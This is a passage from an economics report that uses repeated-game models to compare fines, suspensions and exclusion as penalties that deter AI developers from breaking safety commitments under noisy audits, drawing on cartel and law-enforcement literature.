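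Payments between the firms remove the temptation to undercut. Each firm pays a set amount for every unit it sells, and the others divide the money. With two firms and a payment of *z* per unit, winning a sale from the rival costs a firm 2*z*, because it pays *z* and no longer receives *z* from the rival. If all firms charge the same price, the payments cancel out on average, and chance differences in sales only transfer money between firms. The citric acid cartel had an international accounting firm audit its members' sales reports, and members who had sold too much could compensate the others by buying from them.

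If a firm refuses to pay under this scheme, cooperation ends forever. Noisy evidence can trigger only a payment, not this permanent punishment. Because everyone can see whether a firm has paid, the punishment never falls on an innocent firm by mistake, and keeping the threat in place does no harm.

### How often to review the evidence

Faster audits and faster responses deter better when monitoring is perfect, but they can weaken deterrence when the evidence is noisy. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares the effects of a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and shorter delays before players learn the results. If the players see everything, all three help cooperation in the same way. With noisy evidence, a lower interest rate still helps, but shorter periods and quicker reports can make cooperation harder.

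Levin's example illustrates the benefit of waiting. When all players comply, a bad result occurs 10 percent of the time, and this rises to 60 percent if one player cheats. A player gains 1 by cheating, so if the players respond to each result separately, the penalty must lower each player's payoff by 2. False alarms then lower each player's payoff by an average of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 per round.

Now suppose that the players see the results of two rounds together and impose a penalty only if both are bad. The chance of a false alarm falls to 1 percent. Cheating in one of the rounds raises the chance of a penalty from 1 to 6 percent, so the penalty must be 1/0.05 = 20 to deter cheating. (This ignores discounting within the two rounds.) The average loss from false alarms is still 0.2, but it is spread over two rounds, which makes it 0.1 per round. With three rounds, the penalty rises to 200 and the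 loss per round falls to about 0.07.

The delay in reporting is essential, because if the players learned after the first round that its result was good, they would know that no penalty could follow, and both would cheat in the second. The harsher penalties also require players with a lot to lose. The model counts only the players' own payoffs and leaves out harm to others. A regulator who opened four quarters of audit results at once would punish fewer innocent developers, but an unsafe model might stay on the market for a year before anyone acted.

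Sannikov and Skrzypacz studied the opposite case, in which two firms watch a continuously fluctuating price and can change their output ever more quickly. If the firms can react in a hundredth of the time, cheating during one interval gains a hundredth as much. But a shorter interval also provides less information. Once the intervals are short, the chance of a false alarm that the firms must accept in each interval to deter cheating falls only to roughly a tenth of its previous level. With a hundred times as many intervals, they have about ten times as many false alarms in a year. As the length of the intervals approaches zero, the resulting price wars cancel the entire gain from collusion.

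In their numerical example, perfect collusion would raise profits 12.5 percent above the non-cooperative level, but firms that can adjust output 100 times a year gain at most 1.5 percent. Payments between the firms can't sustain collusion. The price depends only on total output, so if a low price makes one firm pay the other, the recipient has a reason to push the price down. Payments to an outsider could sustain collusion, but only if they had no upper limit. If limited liability caps the payments at what the firms own, collusion still collapses.

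Whether players can sustain cooperation also depends on how news arrives. Sannikov and Skrzypacz contrast their steady noise with the 1991 model, in which news comes as separate events. If a breach makes sudden bad news more likely, some cooperation survives even when players react very quickly. If compliance makes sudden good news more likely, rapid reactions destroy cooperation, because players would have to punish each other for every short interval without news. A whistleblower's disclosure is sudden bad news, while small movements in a developer's daily test scores are closer to steady noise.

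The cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, first tried to police itself by watching a target price. When the price fell, the members accused one another but could not tell who was responsible. They then had their trade association collect each company's sales figures every month, and a company that had sold more than its allotment had to buy lysine from those that had sold less than theirs.

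## Theory: a fine, a suspension and exclusion compared in one model

Unlike a cartel, a regulator can choose between a fine, a suspension and exclusion. The model below compares all three. It is this report's own illustration and does not come from a published source.

### The deterrence condition

One developer faces a regulator that has committed in advance to a penalty. The developer earns π each quarter it is in good standing and nothing while it is out of the market. Each quarter it either keeps its safety commitment or breaks it, and breaking it brings an extra *g* immediately. At the end of the quarter, an audit flags a breach with probability *q* if there was one, and with probability *f* if there wasn't. The regulator can't tell a correct flag from a false one, so it imposes the same penalty for both. The penalty takes effect at the start of the next quarter and lowers the developer's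 continuation value by *L*.

A breach raises the chance of a flag by *q* − *f*, which adds (*q* − *f*)*L* to the expected loss next quarter. The developer therefore complies if

*g* ≤ δ(*q* − *f*)*L*.

Deterrence here depends only on the size of the loss, *L*, so a single payment deters as well as a penalty that lasts forever if both have the same *L*.

False alarms also make *L* costly to a developer that complies. Let *V* be its value in good standing. It earns π now, and next quarter it is worth *V* again, minus an expected loss of *fL*. So *V* = π + δ(*V* − *fL*), which gives

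*V* = (π − δ*fL*) / (1 − δ).

Polinsky and Shavell's *law, public enforcement of* (2008) applies the same reasoning to a one-off offence. Both kinds of error weaken deterrence, because a missed breach lowers the expected penalty for offending and a false alarm raises the expected penalty for obeying.

### The penalties side by side

The developer in this example is smaller than Norwell, has a weaker auditor and is more tempted to breach. It earns $10 million a quarter, has a δ of 0.95 and gains $12 million from a breach. The audit catches half of all breaches and flags 5 percent of compliant quarters. Amounts below are in millions of dollars.

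Deterring the breach takes a loss of at least 12 / (0.95 × 0.45), or 28.1. With a fine, *L* is simply the amount of the fine. A suspension of *T* quarters delays everything the developer expects to earn, so *L* = (1 − δ*ᵀ*)*V*. Since *V* itself depends on *L*, the two equations have to be solved together, and the result is

*V* = π / (1 − δ + δ*f*(1 − δ*ᵀ*)).

For exclusion, δ*ᵀ* is zero and the developer loses all of *V*.

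| Penalty after a flag | Loss from a flag | Deters the breach? | Developer's value if it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | 200.0 |
| Fine of 28.1 | 28.1 | Yes | 173.3 |
| Suspension for three quarters | 25.1 | No | 176.1 |
| Suspension for four quarters | 31.5 | Yes | 170.0 |
| Exclusion in 16.2% of cases | 28.1 | Yes | 173.3 |
| Exclusion in every case | 102.6 | Yes | 102.6 |

The four-quarter suspension costs the compliant developer slightly more than the fine only because suspensions in this model last whole quarters. If the regulator suspended the developer for three quarters and added a fourth in 45 percent of cases, the loss would be 28.1 and the developer would again be worth 173.3.

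Exclusion also deters the breach, but it takes away more than three and a half times as much as deterrence requires. A compliant developer would last an average of 20 quarters, or five years, before a false alarm removed it. If the regulator instead excluded the developer by lottery, with a probability of 16.2 percent after each flag, that average would rise to about 31 years and the threat would still deter the breach. Excluding firms by lottery would be hard to defend in court. But the comparison shows that automatic exclusion does badly here because the penalty is too large for the offence, and that its permanence does no further harm.

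In the previous section, a regulator could justify a harsher penalty by demanding stronger evidence. This audit produces only a flag or no flag, so the regulator cannot demand stronger evidence, and any penalty above 28.1 is wasted.

The developer's own value doesn't show who receives the money it loses. Over time, a compliant developer loses 26.7 to fines from false alarms, all of which goes to the state. With suspensions it loses 30.0, which nobody receives, although rivals may gain some of the lost business. Polinsky and Shavell treat fines as socially costless because they only transfer money, and conclude that the state should use them until the offender's wealth runs out before turning to costlier sanctions. Their costlier sanction is imprisonment, but the argument also applies to suspension. For example, a fine of 11.2 combined with a two-quarter suspension also produces a loss of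 28.1, but keeps the developer out of the market for half as long as the four-quarter suspension.

False alarms also affect decisions other than whether to breach. Polinsky and Shavell point out that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking up a useful activity. A firm that must spend 150 to become a developer would enter this market under the fine but not under certain exclusion. They also note that people may take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault. To cut its risk of a false alarm from 5 to 4 percent for one quarter, the developer would pay up to 0.27 under the fine and 0.97, almost a tenth of its profit, under certain exclusion. Some of that money might go into better safety records, but some would go into lawyers and paperwork.

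### The common ceiling

If fines can be any size, it might seem that a large enough one could deter any breach. But the developer can refuse to pay and leave the market, and it will do so if the fine is larger than the value of staying. It therefore pays a fine *F* only if

*F* ≤ (π − δ*fF*) / (1 − δ), which means *F* ≤ π / (1 − δ + δ*f*).

The right-hand side is also the developer's loss from certain exclusion, here 102.6. The largest fine that the developer would pay to stay thus deters exactly as much as throwing it out. A suspension comes as close as one likes to the same limit if it is long enough, and one of 25 years already costs 102.3. With any of the three penalties, the regulator can deter a gain from breach of up to

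0.95 × 0.45 × 102.6 = 43.8.

At this ceiling the compliant developer is worth 102.6 under either penalty, so it no longer benefits from a fine. Its customers still benefit because the product stays on sale, and the state still benefits because it collects the fine.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a model of AI providers and the firms that buy from them, assumes perfect enforcement and "sufficiently large fines". In this report's model, no fine is large enough once the gain from a breach exceeds 43.8. For a developer with poor prospects (δ = 0.6), that limit is 6.3, so none of the penalties could stop it from taking a gain of 12.

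A better audit raises the ceiling, but how much depends on which error the auditor reduces. Suppose the auditor could either catch 54 percent of breaches instead of 50, or cut false alarms from 5 percent to 1. Both changes widen the gap between *q* and *f* by four percentage points and, for a gain of 12, lower the fine needed to 25.8. Catching more breaches raises the compliant developer's value to 175.5 and the ceiling to 47.7, while cutting false alarms raises them to 195.1 and 78.2, because a developer that is rarely penalized by mistake has much more to lose.

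The regulator could also save money by auditing less often and fining more. Polinsky and Shavell trace this argument to the economist Gary Becker. If the regulator audits a random half of quarters, *q* and *f* both halve, and the fine needed doubles to 56.1. The compliant developer is still worth 173.3, because it pays fines twice as large half as often. But the ceiling drops to 29.0, so the regulator can save money this way only when the gain from a breach is modest.

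### What stands behind a fine

The regulator must respond if the developer doesn't pay the fine. *Infinitely Repeated Games with Public Monitoring and Monetary Transfers* (Goldlücke and Kranz, 2011) studies this problem for players with no outside enforcer. In each period of the model, the players act, see a noisy public signal of what the others did, and then make payments that everyone can see.

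They proved that the players can reach every payoff available in a perfect public equilibrium with a simple arrangement. The players take the same actions every period, and each signal determines who owes what. A player who pays remains in good standing, whatever the signal was. A player who refuses is punished for one period, at the end of which they must pay or be punished again.

Let *u* be a player's average payoff per period in good standing, and *v* its average from the start of its punishment. The largest payment it will ever make is

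δ(*u* − *v*) / (1 − δ),

which is the discounted loss from being punished. If refusing led to nothing worse than good standing, *u* and *v* would be equal and nobody would pay anything. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, had found a similar limit on the pay that an employer can credibly promise when no court enforces the promise.

The same rule applies to the developer. If it could refuse a fine and instead serve a four-quarter suspension, after which it owed nothing, the largest fine it would pay is 31.5, its loss from the suspension. A fine of that size covers the 28.1 needed here, but it would not deter a breach that gained the developer more than 13.5. To collect fines of up to 102.6, the regulator must be prepared to exclude a developer permanently if it never pays.

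After a first missed payment, the regulator could bar the developer until it pays, as in Goldlücke and Kranz's punishment phase, rather than ban it permanently. Waiting a quarter would only postpone the profits that the developer is paying to keep, so it pays at once if the fine is less than its value in good standing. The threat of exclusion still enforces the fine, because a developer that never pays remains barred.

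The final threat depends only on whether the developer has paid, which everyone can see, as in the cartel scheme that Harrington and Skrzypacz studied. It is never carried out against a developer that pays, even if the fine was a mistake.

Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) explain in *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers* that players can always offer an offender a fine "as costly as if the punishment actions were conducted", and carry out the punishment only if the offender doesn't pay. They say this is easiest to see when everyone observes every breach. When the evidence is noisy, players can instead demand larger payments after signals that a breach makes more likely.

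Goldlücke and Kranz's 2011 paper applies the method to Abreu's small example with low, medium and high output. It shows that a temporary penalty can sustain cooperation at a lower δ than the permanent, near-exclusion penalty described earlier. The offender produces the medium output for one period while its rival produces the high output, so the offender loses 4 in that period, and then both cooperate again. This works if δ is at least 5/14 (about 0.357). If the firms can also pay each other, δ need only be at least 1/3. An outside authority could deter cheating with full exclusion at the same threshold, since a firm that cheated would gain 5 now and lose 10 in every later period.

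When players learn from a signal that someone cheated but not who, they may need to make a payment that benefits nobody, and some settings offer no way to do this. Goldlücke and Kranz replace such payments with a chance of moving to a phase that punishes everyone. The 16.2 percent chance of exclusion in the table works the same way.

The ceiling also depends on who receives the fines. In one of Goldlücke and Kranz's examples, two players each earn 1 by cooperating, some signals indicate which player defected, and that player pays the other. Wrongful payments then stay between the two players and cancel out on average, so the false alarm rate doesn't affect how large a temptation they can resist, provided these signals are informative enough. A regulator could achieve a similar effect by sharing its revenue from fines equally among many similar developers, which would roughly double the ceiling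 of 43.8. The danger is that each developer would then profit when the auditor flagged a rival. This does no harm in Goldlücke and Kranz's example because neither player can influence the signals about the other.

### Deposits and probation

A regulator could avoid the problem of collecting a fine by taking the money in advance. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) models networks in which independent operators provide services such as data storage or wireless coverage. Each operator posts a deposit. If it fails an audit, software confiscates, or "slashes", part of the deposit and moves the operator to a probation tier with lower pay. Because the software applies fixed rules, the network closely resembles a regulator that always keeps its word.

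Qazi's condition for honest service is nearly the same as the one above. The slashed amount plus the discounted loss from probation must be at least the gain from cheating divided by how much cheating raises the chance of failing an audit. For the developer in this section, the minimum is 12 / 0.45, or 26.7. This is lower than 28.1 because slashing happens in the same period as the breach, whereas the developer pays the fine a quarter later.

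In Qazi's numerical example, deterrence requires a loss of 20, but operators can deposit only 10. Demotion to probation must supply the other 10. Because operators discount later losses (δ = 0.95), good standing must pay about 10.5 more per period than probation. Honest operators fail 5 percent of audits and so spend 5 percent of their time on probation. Deposits are expensive even for operators that never fail, because locking up capital costs money.

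Longer probation can weaken deterrence in this model. If an operator must pass several audits before its pay rises, it gains little by passing the first, so it has less reason to be honest while on probation. One tier of probation is therefore enough. Suspension doesn't create this problem, because a suspended developer has no customers to serve badly until it returns.

The deposit also relies on exclusion, because after a slash the operator cannot work until it has restored its deposit in full. Qazi also has to assume that starting again under a new identity costs at least as much as the operator would save by escaping probation.

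*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that penalties can lose their deterrent effect if operators don't have to restore their deposits. The operators in the paper promise to answer queries with a particular AI model but can save money by secretly running a cheaper one. If each detected breach costs 20 percent of the remaining deposit, an operator that starts with 100 loses 20 the first time, 16 the second and 12.8 the third. It saves the same amount with every dishonest answer, so a penalty barely large enough to deter the first breach doesn't deter a long series of them.

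Shang and colleagues found that repeated cheating would raise an operator's profits by 1.5 to 8 percent in three existing systems that pass the usual one-round test. Confiscating the whole deposit made every cheating strategy they simulated unprofitable, but an honest operator would then lose it all to a single false alarm. They recommend heavier penalties and more frequent audits for operators with suspicious records. Unlike a penalty that shrinks with repetition, the fine in this section stays at 28.1 however many fines the developer has already paid.

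### What the equivalence assumes

The equivalence between the three penalties assumes, among other things, that the developer is risk-neutral, so that a certain loss of 28.1 is no better or worse than a 16.2 percent chance of losing 173.3. Goldlücke and Kranz consider risk neutrality a sensible approximation for firms, and for individuals if the payments are small relative to lifetime income and financial markets work well.

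Profits, temptations and audit errors must also stay the same from quarter to quarter. In particular, a developer that returns after a year's suspension must get its customers back and still have a competitive model. Otherwise, the suspension costs more than 31.5, and the regulator may have excluded the developer unintentionally.

The regulator must carry out its threats and keep its promises. It has to bar a developer that doesn't pay its fine, even if the public wants the product, and readmit one that has paid or served its suspension.

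Finally, the developer must be able to raise the money. The fine of 28.1 is almost three quarters' profit, and the largest fine it would willingly pay is more than ten quarters' profit. A developer without reserves would have to borrow against its future earnings, and would need a lender who expected those earnings to arrive. If it can raise only 15, it cannot pay 28.1, whatever the threatened penalty for not paying.

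## Theory: when a fine cannot replace exclusion

In the previous section's model, a fine, a suspension and exclusion deter equally well if they cost the developer the same amount. This holds only if the developer can pay, responds to incentives and hides nothing, and the regulator keeps its word. When one of these conditions fails, exclusion is sometimes the better penalty, but a cheaper remedy is often enough.

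### Fewer audits and larger penalties

Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated the chance of catching an offender, the size of the punishment and its form as separate choices for the state. He argued that the state can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing each of them more. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* explains that this argument, taken to its limit, means fines should be as high as possible. If fines cannot exceed what an offender owns, the same reasoning leads to exclusion.

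Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add inspectors who make mistakes. In their model, people applying for something, such as a loan, can fake part of the application. The lender decides how often to check and how heavily to punish. A 40 percent chance of detection with a loss of 2 deters faking as well as a 10 percent chance with a loss of 8.

The lender wrongly flags some honest applicants, and it flags more of them the more it checks. The model assumes that the harm from a false accusation rises faster than the penalty. If the harm rises with the square of the penalty, the policy with few checks and a loss of 8 does four times as much harm to honest applicants as the other policy. A lender that doesn't bear this harm still prefers the policy with few checks, because checks cost money. A planner who counts the harm would check more and punish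 less. With squared harm, the planner's best penalty doesn't depend on how much applicants gain by faking, so if that gain rises, the planner would check more and keep the penalty the same.

An agency that has few auditors and faces no consequences for its mistakes has the same incentives as the lender. Those incentives matter more for exclusion than for a moderate fine, which mostly transfers money.

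Maximum penalties have another drawback. A kidnapper who faces the same sentence for kidnapping as for murder has less reason to spare the victim. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, discuss this problem as marginal deterrence. Abreu could use one penalty for every breach because it deterred all of them. But if some developers will breach anyway, a regulator that excludes them for a minor breach has no heavier penalty left to deter a major one.

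### Developers that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount it owes for the harm it causes. Shavell points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

How much this weakens deterrence depends on what triggers the payment. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million and lowers the chance of a disaster from 5 to 1 percent. Suppose also that the damage would far exceed everything the developer owns.

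- **Strict liability.** The developer pays for any disaster, whatever precautions it took. The precaution saves it 4 percent of its assets on average, so it takes the precaution only if it owns at least $250 million.
- **Negligence.** The developer owes nothing if it took the precaution, which now saves it 5 percent of its assets. It needs to own only $200 million.
- **A penalty for the breach itself.** An auditor catches half of the developers that skip the precaution and wrongly flags 5 percent of those that take it. Ignoring delay, a penalty of 10 / 0.45, or about $22 million, is enough.

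Shavell proves the ranking of the first two rules more generally. The third rule works even when a developer has far smaller assets, because an audit reveals a breach much more often than a breach causes a disaster. Penalties for broken safety commitments can therefore deter developers that are much too small to pay for a catastrophe.

Some developers won't be able to pay even $22 million. Their owners can also pay out cash as dividends, or pledge assets to secured lenders, before any penalty is imposed. Shavell (2005) considers two remedies: minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance. Insurance helps if the insurer can observe precautions and set its premium accordingly. If it can't, the insured firm has less reason to be careful, as Shavell's earlier paper explains. So an insurer of AI developers would need much the same evidence as the regulator.

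A fine cannot take profits that a developer has yet to earn and cannot borrow against, but a regulator can stop the developer from earning them by excluding or suspending it. If the previous section's developer can raise only $15 million of the $28.1 million needed to deter its $12 million breach, the regulator can make up the difference with a short suspension. If the developer lacks the cash to survive the suspension, however, the suspension becomes an exclusion.

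### Termination as an incentive

Employers usually discipline workers by dismissing them rather than fining them. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's (1984) model, an employer catches only some shirkers and dismisses those it catches. Dismissal deters shirking only if the job is worth more to the worker than the alternative, so employers pay more than they need to fill their vacancies. When all employers do this, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal a stronger deterrent.

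Shapiro and Stiglitz suggest that a similar analysis could apply to product and credit markets. *Incentive effects of terminations* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1983) studies credit as well as labour. A borrower who has just defaulted has little money to pay a fine but may badly want another loan, so a bank can threaten not to lend again.

An employer in this model loses very little by dismissing a worker, because it can hire an equally good replacement and never dismisses a worker who made an effort. A regulator that oversees only a few leading developers has no equally good replacement for one it excludes, and because its audit raises false alarms, it will sometimes exclude a developer that kept its commitments.

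Exclusion is also a weaker threat if the managers who skipped the tests can join a rival on similar pay, because it then ruins the firm's shareholders but does the managers little harm.

### Shrinking a firm instead of closing it

*Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) examines how to discipline a firm whose accidents are rare but enormous. The firm's manager can secretly save effort or money by neglecting safety, which makes an accident more likely. Careful firms have accidents too, so closing a firm after every accident is not the best policy.

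The manager starts with no cash but has a stake in the firm, which is the value of the future payments the manager expects to receive. Each accident has to reduce that stake by at least the gain from neglecting safety divided by how much neglect raises the chance of an accident. This is the deterrence condition from the previous section, with accidents in place of audit findings. Any larger reduction is wasteful, because careful managers also have accidents and would suffer it too.

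Limited liability becomes a problem when the stake is small. Suppose a developer runs ten services and saves $2 million a month on each by neglecting safety, which raises the monthly chance of an accident by ten percentage points. To deter this, an accident must cost the developer $20 million per service, or $200 million in all. If its stake is $320 million, one accident leaves it with $120 million to lose, which is less than the $200 million needed to deter further neglect.

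The regulator can solve this by reducing what the developer gains from neglecting safety until the developer has enough left to lose to be deterred. If the regulator closes four of the ten services, neglecting safety on the other six saves $12 million a month. To deter that neglect, the next accident needs to cost the developer only $120 million, which is exactly what it has left. Closing the whole firm with a probability of 40 percent would be worth the same in this model, but it would be harder to put into practice.

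The stake recovers as long as no accident happens, and once it is large enough, the firm may expand again. Whether the firm eventually shrinks away or grows depends on how fast it can expand between accidents. With cheap expansion, one accident every 20 years on average and a manager who discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the formula of Biais and colleagues implies that growth of 2 percent a year is enough to outweigh the downsizing.

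They take this as an argument for rules that tie a bank's permitted size to its capital. An AI regulator could similarly limit how many customers a developer may serve. But in the model, the damage from an accident grows in proportion to the size of the firm. One copy of an AI model that can design a pathogen may be nearly as dangerous as a thousand copies. If so, a smaller developer has less reason to neglect safety but can still do most of the harm a larger one could.

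### Getting more out of a capped fine

The law often caps fines well below what firms could pay. Many US states, for example, limit the fine for breaking an environmental rule to a fixed sum, such as $5,000 a day. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington showed how a regulator can get more deterrence from such fines by varying how often it inspects each firm. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) sets out the model with the following numbers.

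The regulator divides firms into two groups. Each period, it inspects a firm in group 1 with a probability of 20 percent and fines violators $50. In group 2, the probability is 50 percent and the fine is $300. A violator caught in group 1 moves to group 2, and a firm in group 2 that passes an inspection has a 90 percent chance of returning to group 1. Complying costs $200 per period, and δ is 0.9.

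The expected fine in group 2 is just $150, so a firm that looked only one period ahead would never comply. The table shows the total discounted cost of three plans for a firm that looks further ahead.

| The firm's plan | Cost if it starts in group 1 | Cost if it starts in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Violate in group 1, comply in group 2 | $599 | $877 |
| Always violate | $1,000 | $1,500 |

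The second plan is the cheapest. In group 2, complying costs $50 more than the expected fine but gives the firm a 45 percent chance of returning to group 1, where its future costs are $277 lower. After discounting, that chance is worth $112. Harrington called this extra deterrence "leverage".

Firms in group 2 comply at costs above the expected fine of $150 only because they have a chance of return. If that chance is 90 percent after a clean inspection, they comply as long as compliance costs no more than $352.50. If the chance is 10 percent, the limit falls to $172.50, and if they can never return, it falls to $150.

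In this example, the scheme does little to deter firms in group 1, which violate whenever compliance costs more than $10. Over time, a firm following the second plan spends about 31 percent of periods in group 2 and complies only then. This is better than no compliance, but it would be a poor result if a single breach could be catastrophic.

Cason and Gangadharan also describe a 1984 model by Joseph Greenberg that adds a third group, for habitual offenders, which no firm can leave. This group can greatly reduce violations if inspectors never make mistakes. But if they sometimes accuse compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up in the third group and the regulator has to inspect all of them in every period. Exclusion based on fallible audits would likewise eventually remove every firm.

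In *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Friesen (2001) proposes moving firms into the closely inspected group at random and releasing them only after an inspection shows that they comply. This scheme needs fewer inspections than Harrington's. It also suits fallible audits, because a false alarm cannot put a firm in the group, though it can delay the firm's release.

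Harrington wanted to explain why firms often comply even though expected fines are small. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a rival explanation, in which the regulator tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. If that is right, polluters' compliance record is weaker evidence for moving firms between groups.

### What a price cannot do

In his 1984 article "Prices and Sanctions", the legal scholar Robert Cooter defined a price as money that people pay for doing what the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing what it forbids. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a short review in the magazine *Regulation*, summarises his argument. People pay a little more when they do a little more of something that has a price, whereas with a sanction the penalty jumps as soon as they cross the legal line. Slightly raising or lowering a sanction therefore doesn't change what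 most people do, but they react strongly if the line moves.

Whether a penalty works as a sanction or a licence fee depends on its size, not its form. If the fine for the developer above were $20 million, a breach would add only $8.6 million to its expected costs. The developer would skip the tests every quarter and pay the fine as a licence fee whenever the auditor caught it. A fine of $28.1 million only just works as a sanction. If the regulator had underestimated the gain from a breach by a few million dollars, the fine would again be a licence fee.

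A larger fine provides a margin for error. At $40 million, it deters gains of up to $17.1 million and reduces a compliant developer's value from $173.3 million to $162 million. Exclusion, if certain, deters gains of up to $43.8 million but reduces that value to $102.6 million.

Cooter advised officials to use prices when they can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity is best. He advised sanctions when they know what people should do but can't measure the harm. Skipped safety tests fit the second description better, because a regulator can know which tests a developer promised to run, but nobody can measure the expected harm from skipping one.

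Money cannot make up for some harms. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, gives the example of a parent whose child has died. He argues that damages in such cases should aim to deter. If social norms require someone to spend $100 to reduce the risk of a child's death by one in 10,000, liability of $100 / 0.0001, or $1 million, gives them a reason to spend it. This figure does not measure the value of the child's life.

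The same reasoning applies to irreversible harm from AI. Neither a fine nor exclusion can undo a catastrophe, but both can deter the breach that might lead to one. However, Cooter's argument assumes that courts make no errors and that the people they punish are rational, informed and solvent.

### Removing a developer that will not comply

Some developers will breach whatever the penalty. One may expect to fail within a year, another may stand to gain more from a breach than its whole future is worth, and a third may be reckless. The only way to prevent further breaches is to stop such developers from operating, which economists of law enforcement call incapacitation. The threat of exclusion barely deters a failing developer, which has little to lose, but excluding it still protects the public.

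A regulator first has to work out which developers these are. Suppose one developer in ten breaches every quarter regardless of the penalty and the other nine always comply. The audit again catches half of breaches and flags 5 percent of compliant quarters. After one flag, the chance that the developer is a persistent breacher is 53 percent. After flags in two consecutive quarters it is 92 percent, and after three it is 99 percent. If the regulator excluded developers at the first flag, almost half of those excluded would be compliant. But if it waited for two flags in a row, a persistent breacher could continue for six quarters on average.

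How soon the regulator should stop a developer depends on the harm a persistent breacher would cause. Suppose each developer's products are worth $15 million a quarter to society, and a persistent breacher causes expected harm of $20 million a quarter. Stopping a developer is then worthwhile if the chance that it is a persistent breacher exceeds 75 percent, so the regulator should wait for a second flag. If the expected harm is $100 million a quarter, the threshold falls to 15 percent and the regulator should act on the first flag, even though it will often stop a developer that is not a persistent breacher.

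This is the strongest case for taking developers off the market quickly, but it doesn't require a permanent ban. The regulator can suspend the developer at the first flag and readmit it only after a more thorough audit. The ordinary audit isn't enough, because it would clear a persistent breacher half the time. An innocent developer can then return, while a persistent breacher stays out for as long as it would fail the thorough audit. Permanent exclusion adds protection only if no audit could reliably show that a developer has become safe.

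### Paying to hide a breach

A developer can also respond to a penalty by making its breaches harder to find. It might keep fewer records, move risky work to an affiliate or train staff to give auditors guarded answers. Malik (1990) showed in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* that the cost of such efforts is a reason not to set fines as high as possible.

Suppose that the developer in the running example can pay $10 million to cut the auditor's chance of catching a breach from 50 to 20 percent. With a fine of $28.1 million, hiding the breach would save the developer only $8 million in expected penalties, which is less than it costs, so the fine still deters the $12 million breach. If exclusion is certain once a breach is caught, hiding the breach would save $29.2 million. A developer that breaches will then pay to hide it, and the largest gain that exclusion can deter falls by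 almost half, from $43.8 million to $24.6 million. Exclusion still deters more than the fine, but the auditor misses more of the breaches that do happen.

A fine as large as the developer's loss from exclusion would create the same temptation. The problem comes from the size of the penalty, and exclusion is always a large penalty.

In some models, harsher penalties backfire. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* describes conditions under which deterrence falls as the expected punishment becomes more severe, because the chance of detection depends on the penalty. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) found that higher fines can lead cartels to overcharge customers by more, because members put more resources into avoiding detection. They predict this only where there is a leniency programme, which gives lighter treatment to cartel members who confess.

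*Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* finds that the best fine is the largest possible one if inspections are a surprise, but may be smaller if the regulator announces them. Developers can easily predict audits that take place before every release, so these audits count as announced inspections.

### Whether the regulator will go through with it

Biais and colleagues assume that both sides can commit fully to their contract. They need this assumption because, when downsizing or liquidation is due, both sides could gain by calling it off. A regulator about to exclude a developer is in a similar position, because the breach has already happened, customers want the product, and the developer promises to comply in future.

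The more a developer stands to gain from a breach, the more likely it must think exclusion is for the threat to deter it. In the running example, the threat deters a breach worth $12 million if the developer believes there is at least a 16.2 percent chance that the regulator will exclude it after a flag. For a breach worth $40 million, that chance must be at least 84 percent. Doubt therefore weakens deterrence most when the gain is too large for a moderate fine to deter the breach, which is when a regulator would most want to rely on exclusion.

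Farrell and Maskin's theory of renegotiation shows why a fine is less likely than exclusion to be renegotiated away. An agreement fails their test if it ever leads to a point at which all the players would rather switch to another part of the same agreement. Exclusion fails if the developer and the public would both be better off letting the developer continue. A fine passes, because waiving it would benefit the developer but lose the state money. Farrell and Maskin studied players who punish one another, but the same reasoning applies when a regulator collects the fine.

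Exclusion can still deter breaches when it is open to renegotiation, because the developer would pay a great deal to stay in the market and the regulator can demand money in return for leniency. If the two sides always settle for half of what the developer is worth in good standing, the threat deters breaches that would gain the developer up to $29 million. Exclusion then works as a negotiated fine, and its effect depends on how hard the regulator bargains.

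The threat of a fine must also be credible, because a developer may refuse to pay. But a court can seize money from the developer's bank account without taking the product away from customers. If the regulator has to bar the developer until it pays, the developer can end the ban at any time by paying, so customers are likely to lose the product only briefly. The regulator then has to withstand a few weeks of complaints, whereas with exclusion it would have to withstand them permanently.

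Doubts about whether the regulator will follow through therefore weaken exclusion more than they weaken fines or short suspensions. A fine loses this advantage if it is large enough to put the developer out of business, because the regulator then has the same reasons to back down as it does with exclusion.

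## Theory: formal models of competing AI developers

The model of a regulator in the last two sections mostly keeps a developer's profits and temptation the same every quarter. But AI developers are racing one another, and a disaster caused by one could ruin them all. The seven models below show how strong the temptation to race may be and what can restrain it. This is relevant to choosing a penalty, although none of the models compares a fine or a suspension with exclusion.

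### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from zero to a common top speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate below that top speed and determines how capable AI can be without danger. Once the leading firm crosses this threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Firms "race" if they develop at top speed and "pace" if they keep exactly to the threshold.

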